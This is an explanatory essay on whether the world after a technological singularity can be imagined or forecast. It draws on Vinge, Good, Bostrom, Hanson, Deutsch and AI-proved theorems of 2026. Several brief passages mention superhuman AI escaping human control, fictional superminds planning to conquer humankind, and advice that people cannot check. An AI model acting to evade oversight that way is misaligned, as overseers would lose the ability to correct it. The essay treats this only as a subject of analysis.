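# Whether the technological singularity can be imagined, and whether forecasts beyond it make sense

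## The singularity and the claim that it cannot be imagined

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. Most people who write about it expect that intelligence to come from computers. They disagree about whether the event would be a singularity because change would be so fast, because new minds would drive it, or because nobody beforehand could know what came next.

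The idea that the singularity cannot be imagined has become an objection to the whole subject, the visualisation objection. It holds that people cannot picture a world run by minds far more capable than their own, any more than they can picture an edge of space or a time before time. It concludes that there is nothing meaningful to say about such a world and that forecasts of it are stories. The objection contains several claims, some much stronger than others. It is harder to pin down because the word "singularity" has had several meanings since writers first applied it to history.

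### From von Neumann to Vinge

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity in an equation becomes infinite or undefined. Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had helped to found modern computing. He recalled that one of their conversations centred on the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

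Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Ulam does not make clear which of the two friends supplied the phrase, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines or foresight. A way of life can end while people know quite well what will replace it. In the preceding sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", which is a forecast about a changed world, though not a detailed one.

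The statistician I. J. Good added thinking machines to the idea of a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines that were better designers. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

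In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess about the later machines that machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

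Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's argument. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, prints part of a 2001 interview in which Vinge dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a short piece in the magazine *Omni* from January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in *Omni* that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will move "far beyond our understanding", and that this change is as hard to see into as the middle of a black hole. Part of his evidence was that science-fiction writers who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

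Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. It could come from computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the human brain. Smarter minds would then speed up progress, including the creation of still smarter minds on a still shorter time scale. The best analogy he found was the step from animals to people. Natural selection tries things out slowly in the world, while people run what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower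 animals.

Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because at that point "our old models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations now reached the unknowable in the near future. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

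Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. In his account, speed alone does not make the future after the singularity unknowable. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. But "unknowable" was stronger than his own practice from the start, since his essay makes many guesses about that future. He suggested that people may die out, that human-like programs may do narrow work inside larger minds, and that a person who lived long enough might outgrow any fellow-feeling with their earlier self. He believed the way to guess well was to think hard about strong superhumanity.

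Vinge made a milder claim in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had gathered comments on Vinge's idea and then opened a two-week discussion on an email list. In a message to that list, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his point to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Such progress could be harder to understand without being unknowable. A reply on the list, also headed *Singularity*, quotes Vinge as saying that he liked to speculate about the post-human world and thought some scenarios likelier than others, which is a form of forecasting.

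### Sorting the meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, was annoyed that people kept mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
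| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far weirder than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smart enough to improve minds close a loop, and each gain helps with the next | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits |

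In this scheme, Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil represents the accelerating change school.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who makes predictions for 2099 by extending the present trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. They also contradict the strong explosion claim, under which progress would outrun the old trend once machines did the inventing. Nobody can therefore consistently believe every claim made under the name "singularity". The visualisation objection needs only one of the six claims,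 the strong version of the event horizon. The core version is not enough to support it, since people might still say a few true things about a future weirder than science fiction.

Nine years earlier, in one of the comments that Hanson gathered, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had more sharply distinguished at least three things meant by "singularity". *Verticality* is technological development that becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of minds that far surpass the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *Unpredictability* is a point past which people can predict next to nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and Unpredictability did not, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature.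 Bostrom called this question purely verbal but still wanted an answer, so that people would stop talking past each other.

Verticality and Superintelligence together do not imply Unpredictability. Verticality concerns a rate of change, and a fast process can be easy to predict. A stone falling down a well keeps gaining speed, but it will clearly end up at the bottom. Superintelligence concerns the abilities of minds that do not exist yet, while Unpredictability concerns what people can know today. Reaching Unpredictability requires another premise, for instance that nobody can learn anything beforehand about what the new minds will want or what will constrain them. Bostrom doubted that premise, since people will build the first such minds and should be able to influence their values.

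Bostrom also pointed out that Unpredictability is a strong claim, because it means that nobody can know about the world after superintelligence, not just that people know little about it. He thought it unfortunate that some writers had made it part of the definition of the singularity, because this discouraged them from thinking further.

Other philosophers have defined the singularity without including the claim that it cannot be imagined. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines it as an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". Under this definition, a person can believe in the singularity and try to forecast its results without contradiction. They may fail, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, so anyone who claims they will fail needs a separate argument.

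### Four claims in one objection

"Unimaginable" is about as loose a word as "singularity". Somebody who applies it to the future after superintelligence may mean any of these:

- Nobody can *picture* that future, in the sense of forming an image of it or a sense of what living in it would be like.
- Nobody can *understand* it, even with a patient explanation to hand.
- Nobody can *predict* it, in whole or in part, better than by guessing.
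- Nobody can *plan* for it, because people have no way to choose what they do now by its effects then.

The early texts contain doubts about whether people can picture, understand, predict or plan for the singularity. Good's "unimaginable" is most naturally read as a remark about picturing it. Vinge wrote about understanding in 1983, and the opaque wall he described in 1993 is mainly a limit on prediction. He comes close to ruling out planning too when he calls the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control" in the 1993 essay. But later in the essay he writes that people are the initiators and are free to set the initial conditions so that events go less badly than they might, even if it is hard to tell which nudge is the right one.

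A solar eclipse shows that someone can lack any one of the four abilities (picturing, understanding, predicting and preparing for an event) and still have the other three. An astronomer blind from birth cannot picture an eclipse, but can understand its geometry, work out its date and arrange a public lecture for it. A court astrologer who has seen eclipses and has good tables can predict the next one and warn the king without knowing that the Moon covers the Sun. Someone who knows all about eclipses but has lost the almanac cannot predict the next one, but can still keep eclipse glasses ready. A prisoner in a windowless cell may remember what an eclipse looks like, and know its cause and when the next one is due, but be unable to prepare for it.

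So an argument for one of the four claims is not yet an argument for the others. The visualisation objection starts from the claim that we cannot picture the singularity and concludes that forecasts beyond it are worthless, without showing that one follows from the other. The programmer Hal Finney noticed this gap during the 1998 email discussion. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he allowed that the mental life of the new minds may be "far beyond anything we can imagine", but said people might still successfully predict some of their behaviour, just as ants do with humans (Finney, 1998).

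Planning still requires some ability to predict. If nobody could say even which of two present choices was likelier to end well, nobody could plan. The person without the almanac can prepare only because they know a good deal else about eclipses. Bostrom argued that anyone convinced by such radical scepticism about the singularity would have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way.

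### The word in 2025 and 2026

People now use the word with little regard for these distinctions. Over eighteen months, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described humanity as past the event horizon, then inside the singularity, and then on the eve of it.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He then made forecasts, which would be impossible past an event horizon in Vinge's sense. Systems that figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant, and people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He did say that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he was confident that the discoveries would come fast even though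 he could not picture them.

Altman's essay best fits the sense of "singularity" as accelerating change. He describes "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and a singularity that "happens bit by bit". The essay fits the sense of an intelligence explosion less well, because he calls the use of current tools to build better AI only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

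In July 2026 Sam Altman told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the word as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, which would make it the intelligence explosion. That is the broadcaster's interpretation, and the remark could equally refer to accelerating change. It is harder to read as a claim about unpredictability, because Altman immediately predicted that the singularity would be "hugely positive".

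In an interview released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the word to mean the point where change outruns people's ability to follow it. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes AI that transcends human control and comprehension. Both readings lean towards the event-horizon sense of the term, and some of Altman's remarks support them. He said he found it hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, and that he could make no confident prediction about 2029. But he also said that although the order of inventions would probably be very unpredictable, "the trend seems certain at this point", and he expected the common cold to become a thing of the past. He wants limits on AI partly to keep people able to make good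 predictions, so he must think they can still avoid losing that ability.

It is odd to describe the singularity as under way in July and as about to begin in December, and the December interview itself contains both positions. In it, Altman asks how people are "supposed to live through the singularity". In an edited Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he also describes what living through it has been like so far, and says the strangest part is what has happened to his sense of time.

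The remarks can be reconciled if "singularity" changes its meaning between them. A person can be in the middle of accelerating change and on the eve of a full intelligence explosion, and Altman described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people have yet to push. The black-hole image also helps a little, because somebody falling into a black hole crosses the horizon before meeting the singularity. "Past the event horizon" in 2025 and "on the eve" in 2026 could therefore both describe a process that can no longer be stopped. The July remark still doesn't fit between them. Because the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders notes, no observation would settle which of the three remarks was right.

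## Picturing a thing, understanding it and experiencing it

René Descartes observed in 1641 that people can reason exactly about shapes they cannot picture. His example, in the Sixth Meditation of *Meditations on First Philosophy*, was the chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand sides. When he thinks of a triangle, he understands that it has three sides and also pictures them. He understands a chiliagon just as well, but he cannot picture its thousand sides in the same way. When he tries, he gets a confused image of a figure with a great many sides. He adds that this image would do equally well for a shape with ten thousand sides, and that it is no use for finding out how the two shapes differ.

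It is easy to work out a chiliagon's properties without picturing it. The interior angles of a polygon with n sides add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees, because n − 2 triangles fill it. The angles of a chiliagon, which has 1,000 sides, therefore add up to 179,640 degrees, and if the figure is regular, each is 179.64 degrees. The number of diagonals is n(n − 3)/2, which comes to 498,500 for the chiliagon and 49,985,000 for a figure with ten thousand sides. The sides of a regular chiliagon drawn inside a circle one metre in radius would lie within five thousandths of a millimetre of the circle, so a person looking at it would learn less about it from the sight than from its definition.

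People can at least look at a chiliagon, but they can't look at a four-dimensional cube, which needs a fourth direction at right angles to length, breadth and height. The mathematician Thomas Banchoff nevertheless counts its parts in *Counting the Faces of Higher-Dimensional Cubes*. Sliding a square at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube, and sliding a cube in the fourth direction sweeps out a four-dimensional cube. The four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, 8 from the original cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. It has 32 edges, 12 from each position and 8 traced out by the moving corners. It has 24 square faces, 6 from each position and 12 swept out by the moving edges. It also contains 8 cubes, which are the first cube, the last cube and the 6 swept out by the moving faces.

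A single formula covers every dimension. The number of k-dimensional cubes in an n-dimensional cube is

Q(k, n) = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ × n! / (k! (n − k)!)

The derivation starts at one corner, where n edges meet. Any k of those edges mark out one k-dimensional cube, so the number of such cubes at the corner is n!/(k!(n − k)!), the number of ways to choose k things from n. Multiplying by the 2ⁿ corners counts each of these cubes 2ᵏ times, once for each of its own corners, so dividing the result by 2ᵏ gives the correct total.

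| Figure | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes | Four-dimensional cubes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 2 | 1 | | | | 3 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | | | 9 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | | 27 |
| Four-dimensional cube | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 1 | 81 |

The totals are powers of three, and Banchoff explains why. Cutting each edge of a cube into three divides it into 27 small cubes: one at each corner, one along each edge, one in the middle of each face, and one in the centre. Cutting a four-dimensional cube the same way gives 81 smaller ones. A person can therefore check the count and see why it must be right without having seen the object. Geometers work with curved space in a similar way.

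The visualisation objection relies on the rule that people can say nothing meaningful about what they cannot picture, and both figures are counterexamples to it.

### What it is like

Picturing a thing also differs from knowing what it is like to undergo it. Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) made this difference famous. Most bats find their way by echolocation, calling out and perceiving the world by the echoes. Anyone can picture a bat doing this, but Nagel argued that the picture leaves out how the echoes seem to the bat. He considered imagining himself with webbed arms and poor eyesight, hanging upside down all day and catching insects in his mouth at dusk. That would tell him, at best, what it would be like for Nagel to behave like a bat. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, which he could not imagine from his own experience. He concluded that there are facts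 that human concepts cannot reach.

If he is right, part of the visualisation objection is true. Minds much more capable than ours, if they have experiences at all, may have some that no person can know from the inside. But people can still know a great deal about such minds, as they do about bats. Biologists don't know how echolocation feels to a bat, yet they know that an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. They also know that bats call faster and faster as they close in on an insect, so they can predict what an approaching bat will do next.

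Bostrom made the same distinction in his 1998 comment on Vinge. Even if people knew that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible, they might find it very hard to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. If they did work it out, they might still have no sense of how that pleasure would feel. Bostrom accepted that posthumans could in this respect be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop people from predicting many aspects of what posthumans would do or how they would think.

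Vinge was unsure whether the inner life of a superhuman would be strange at all. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints part of an interview in which Vinge says he had tried, in his stories, to imagine emotions that superhumans have and people lack. But he also suggests that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than a human one, with all the extra ability in parts it is not aware of. He thought this "fairly imaginable", since people already depend on a lot of mental activity they don't notice. This is only speculation, but it gives a reason not to assume that a far more capable mind would be unimaginable from within.

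### Stories that nobody can write

A defender of the visualisation objection can grant all of this and still make a better argument. People wrote the definitions of the chiliagon and the four-dimensional cube, and everything true of the figures follows from those definitions. Biologists can study bats. Nobody has a definition of the world after superintelligence, and nobody can observe it. Its most powerful inhabitants would act on ideas that no human has had, and a person could not describe those ideas in advance without thinking of them first. In this version of the objection, the obstacle is that people are not clever enough to produce the ideas, and whether they can form mental pictures hardly matters.

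Science-fiction writers met this difficulty in their work. Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain scientists have linked to a huge database. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human with an amplified mind. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*. According to Vinge's account, quoted in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The writer Ted Chiang gives the same words in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*. *YouCannotWriteThatStory* gives a longer version, in which Campbell adds that he could not write the story either. Vinge's wording is better evidence because he received the letter.

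Vinge wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Yudkowsky later turned the lesson into a rule, Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know what such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. (A related principle, that nobody can predict exactly where a better chess player will move, concerns prediction.)

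Writers have found several ways round the rule, most of which avoid writing the character. Vinge advised keeping supermen offstage, or showing them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in one of his stories. Vinge later noticed that a superman could also be senile, as in the television comedy *Quark*. Chiang traces the evasions back to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. The superhuman in it is a boy who dies before he can do much. In two later stories, "The Man Who Evolved" and *Seeds of Life*, the superhumans die or degenerate before they can carry out their plans to conquer humankind. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), most of the superhumans prefer to stay hidden, which Chiang calls a viable but less interesting solution. Those who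 come together eventually choose death over a war with the whole planet.

Vinge used a more ingenious method in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He divided the galaxy into "zones of thought", regions with different limits on how intelligent anything can be. Godlike minds exist far out, while the human characters live where such minds cannot function. This let him set the story in the distant future without having to narrate the singularity.

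An author can, to a limited extent, portray a character smarter than themselves without keeping that character out of view. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose. According to LessWrong, this makes a fast mind easier to depict than a better one, which is the distinction Vinge drew between weak and strong superhumanity. Yudkowsky agrees that a character can show more intelligence than the writer put in as labour, but the writer still has to put in work.

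*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), a post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calls Campbell's refusal silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. But an author can describe a flight to the Moon without being able to fly there, whereas no author can write a brilliant argument without thinking of one. The post's comparison with animals is more convincing. People may be unable to imagine being a dog, but they can still study how a dog perceives the world.

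Campbell was probably right about the story in front of him. A story needs particulars, such as the exact plan, joke or remark, but a forecast can leave most of them out. Someone who couldn't write a line of a great physicist's notebook can still predict that the physicist will want laboratory time and dislike committee meetings. Campbell's refusal is good evidence that people cannot invent the thoughts of much better minds, but it doesn't show whether they could follow those thoughts if someone explained them.

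### The goldfish and the universal explainer

Vinge doubted even that. In a passage that More also reprints, he asks the reader to imagine bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997 in a time machine. Within a day or two, Vinge says, you could explain to him how the world works, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same treatment "would remain permanently clueless". Ordinary technical progress leaves people in Twain's position, but the singularity would leave them in the goldfish's. Vinge still used the comparison in 2008, when he told an interviewer that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. In that interview, which David Orban prints on a page also called *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge sides more strongly with the event horizon than most people, but he qualifies the comparison for a transition that takes years.

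The goldfish only illustrates a claim, but the philosopher Colin McGinn came closer to an argument in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), where he defined cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a grasp of that property or theory. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to things that people can. Human brains also evolved, with their own particular equipment for forming concepts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that equipment were good enough for every truth. McGinn suspected that people are closed to whatever links the brain to conscious experience, but he insisted that this would make the link no less real or natural.

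Evidence for closure is hard to find, because a question that people will never answer looks to them just like one they have not answered yet. Closure to one truth also does not imply closure to everything related to it. If McGinn is right about consciousness, anaesthetists can never understand what they switch off, but they can still predict within narrow limits when a patient will wake up.

Vinge's goldfish comparison ranks creatures by intelligence and assumes that none can understand another much further up. Hanson disputed this ranking, arguing that understanding depends mainly on whether a mind can think abstractly, and then on how much it knows about minds. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and restricted systems, which cannot. Goldfish have restricted minds. People moved from restricted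 to general when they acquired general language, and there may be no later change of the same importance. Hanson noted that some very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail.

Hanson granted that the best understanding of new minds might need concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or learn them from others. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work. This is a good reply to the goldfish comparison but a weaker one to McGinn, because it shows that people have a kind of generality that goldfish lack without showing that human generality is complete. A system can look general to its users because they never run into the questions it cannot express.

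The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a human mind can in principle come to understand whatever any mind can explain. He draws an analogy with universal computers. A simple calculating machine can do only a few tasks, but a machine that can run any program can compute anything that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in the same way. On his account, a superhuman mind could understand something people did not only because it was faster or had more memory, and people can make up for both with tools. He regards the claim that some things must still stay beyond us as an appeal to the supernatural, because it implies that the world is not explicable.

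The weak point is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk with paper and a rulebook can carry out any program and is universal in that sense, but it doesn't follow that the clerk understands what the program is about. Deutsch could answer that understanding is something a brain computes, so a person with the right ideas would be running the right program and would understand. But that answer depends on whether a human brain can acquire the right ideas in a form it can use, and the theory of universal computers doesn't settle that.

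Even if he is right, "given enough time and memory" is a large condition. A commenter below Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether people could work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with pen and paper. In principle they could. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work and over a thousand years to reproduce a move on which it spent three minutes. Vinge gives the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, so explaining a morning's thoughts to a jailer would take centuries.

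Memory is the other half of the condition. Another contributor to the 1998 discussion doubted that any thoughts were intrinsically beyond human understanding, but accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. The contributor compared this limitation to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes, and contrasted it with the deeper difference between any computer and a wristwatch. The comparison is meant to be reassuring, but the two computers differ a good deal in practice when the program is large. Writing things down helps, but a reader who has to look up page 3 again to follow page 900 may check every line without ever seeing how the parts fit together.

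Hanson answered that individual people can handle only limited complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit. Groups already understand things that no member understands alone, such as an airliner, whose engineers each know a part and trust one another for the rest. Dividing the work helps less if new material arrives faster than the group can divide it. A person who needs ten thousand years to follow an explanation is not closed to it in McGinn's sense, but will not live long enough to understand it.

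### Proofs that machines found

For a long time, only analogies supported this argument. Some evidence for it appeared in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read the solutions.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of rules, each relating two unknowns so that knowing one fixes the other, such as "x is three hours later than y on the clock". If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by picking a starting value, following the rules, and trying another value if they clash. Khot conjectured that once a few rules have to fail, it is NP-hard even to tell whether almost all the rules can hold together or hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family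 of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that for many optimisation problems it is also NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard method of approximation.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She first reacted by texting that the AI's version "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She found much of it unclear and said it mentioned earlier results without discussing them properly. She also said it introduced a completely new construction. The next day, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs in OpenAI's release had yet been understood by any human, and that the race to understand them had just started.

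Those messages show that Moshkovitz, unlike a goldfish, could tell which parts were obscure, which leaned on earlier work and which were new. Other people soon described the new part. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release from the same month, calls it a "latent alphabet gadget". Roughly, the gadget encodes answers and adds random noise to them. The noise hardly ever changes the result for an honest encoding, but any sufficiently rich set of simple linear tests detects it at least one time in eight. This leaves a dishonest encoding so little room for complexity that a theorem human mathematicians had already proved can be used to deal with it, without modifying the theorem.

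It also helped that nobody had to understand the proof to trust it. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and *What the Machine Invented* counts 475 files in it. Mathematicians therefore knew that the conjecture was true before they knew why. The same was true of another AI discovery, an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the formal version was making mathematicians confident that the statement was true, while the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

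People got further with a result of 23 November 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Researchers had long been able to find one in time proportional to the number of links, but only by using random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found an equally fast method without random choices, which had eluded researchers for decades. They present it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, already cites. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI"; their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

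Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than checking it. A careful person can confirm a proof line by line without any idea where it is going, but finding a shorter one requires knowing what each part is for. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) concerns how to choose a tree of links so that no single link has to carry too much traffic. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, discovered the first algorithm, and the human authors replaced its way of breaking up the network with a simpler one. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), by Lawrence Hollom, takes readers gently through an elementary proof by Karingula and Lovett. The conjecture says that if you have any number of arrows of length at most one, in any number of dimensions, you can reverse some of them so that the sum stays within a fixed bound along every axis. It was proved, in Hollom's words, "in a flurry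 of AI developments".

Some evidence points the other way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports complaints from mathematicians that AI proofs are hard to interpret, dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". The study had AI systems prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and compared the results cited in the proofs. These overlapped nearly twice as much between AI runs as between AI and human proofs, and divergence was more likely where proofs were more complex. If that pattern continued, the hardest results would have the least familiar proofs. Still, people can follow the AI proofs of Euclid's propositions, even when the approach is unfamiliar.

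On the whole, these cases favour Hanson. Systems that beat experts at their own problems produced ideas that experts could check, partly describe, and in several cases improve. But the gap in ability was much smaller than the one in Vinge's comparison. People had posed the problems and could state each of them in a paragraph. Human mathematicians were also not far behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The systems had also learned from human writing, so it is not very surprising that their inventions fit human theories. Much more capable minds might work on questions that no human knows how to ask.

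Mathematics is also the most favourable subject for the test. Its objects, such as the chiliagon, have exact definitions, and a program such as Lean can verify a proof that no reader has fully understood. No such program exists for checking a foreign policy or a plan to reorganise an economy. If a superhuman adviser recommended one, people might follow every sentence of the explanation and still be unable to tell whether it was right.

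The limits that time puts on human understanding are already visible. OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 problems. If an expert needed a month to digest each solution, one person would take 31 years, and a few hundred experts would take about a month. Experts could manage that once, but they could not keep up if such a release came every week, even if a patient human could understand everything the machines produced.

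## The comparison with the edge of space and the beginning of time

The visualisation objection compares the world after superintelligence with an edge of space and a time before time. Philosophers argued about puzzles involving both for more than two thousand years. Nobody learned to picture the edge or the first moment, but people found out a good deal about what was wrong with the questions.

### The edge of the heavens and the time before creation

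Archytas of Tarentum, a Greek mathematician of the fourth century BC, imagined arriving at the outermost edge of the heavens and asked whether he could stretch out his hand or his staff. In the fragment quoted in Laraudogoitia's *The Genesis of a Manifold with Boundary*, he argues that it would be strange if he couldn't, but that if he could, something must lie outside. The tip of the staff would then mark a new edge, where he could stand and ask the same question. Because he could repeat this forever, he concluded that what lies outside has no limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle rejected the argument and believed in a limited universe, while the Stoics, the Epicureans, Locke and Newton adapted it.

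The argument is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have consistent descriptions of spaces with an edge, such as a disc together with its rim. A man at the edge could not stretch his arm past it, even with no wall in the way, because there would be nowhere for the arm to go. This is hard to picture and goes against ordinary assumptions about space, but it involves no contradiction.

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, took up the puzzle about time around the year 400. In New Advent's translation of *The Confessions (Book XI)*, his opponents asked what God was doing before he made heaven and earth. If God was idle, they asked, why did he not stay idle? If he formed a new wish to create, something in him had changed, so he was not truly eternal. If he had always wished it, creation should always have existed too. Augustine knew a joke reply, that God was preparing hell for people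 who pry into mysteries, but he refused to use it because he would rather admit ignorance than mock somebody for asking a deep question.

Augustine's own answer was that God made time along with everything else. No time passed before creation in which God could have been idle, so it makes no sense to ask what he was doing then, "for there was no then when time was not". Augustine could say this without being able to picture time or even define it. Soon afterwards he admits that he knows what time is only as long as nobody asks him to explain it.

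### Kant's two proofs

Kant made the puzzles look worse in *The Antinomy of Pure Reason* by offering a proof for each of two opposite answers. An antinomy is a pair of conflicting claims that both seem provable.

Kant's thesis is that the world has a beginning in time and a limit in space. If it had no beginning, an infinite series of states would have been completed by now. But an infinite series is by definition one that can't be completed by going through its members one after another, so the world must have had a beginning. Similarly, to think of an infinite world as a whole, a person would have to add up its parts one by one, which would take an infinite time.

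The antithesis is that the world has no beginning in time and no limit in space. If the world had begun, an empty time would have come before it. No moment of empty time differs from any other, so nothing could make the world start at one moment rather than another. If the world were limited in space, it would lie in empty space and be related to it. Kant argued that empty space is not an object, so this would be a relation to nothing.

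Neither proof is as strong as Kant believed. A past with no beginning has no starting point to count forwards from, so there is no count to complete. Kant also knew that some philosophers thought the world could have a first moment with no empty time before it, but he dismissed this because he thought a world limited in space and time must have emptiness around it. Physicists later returned to something very like the idea he rejected.

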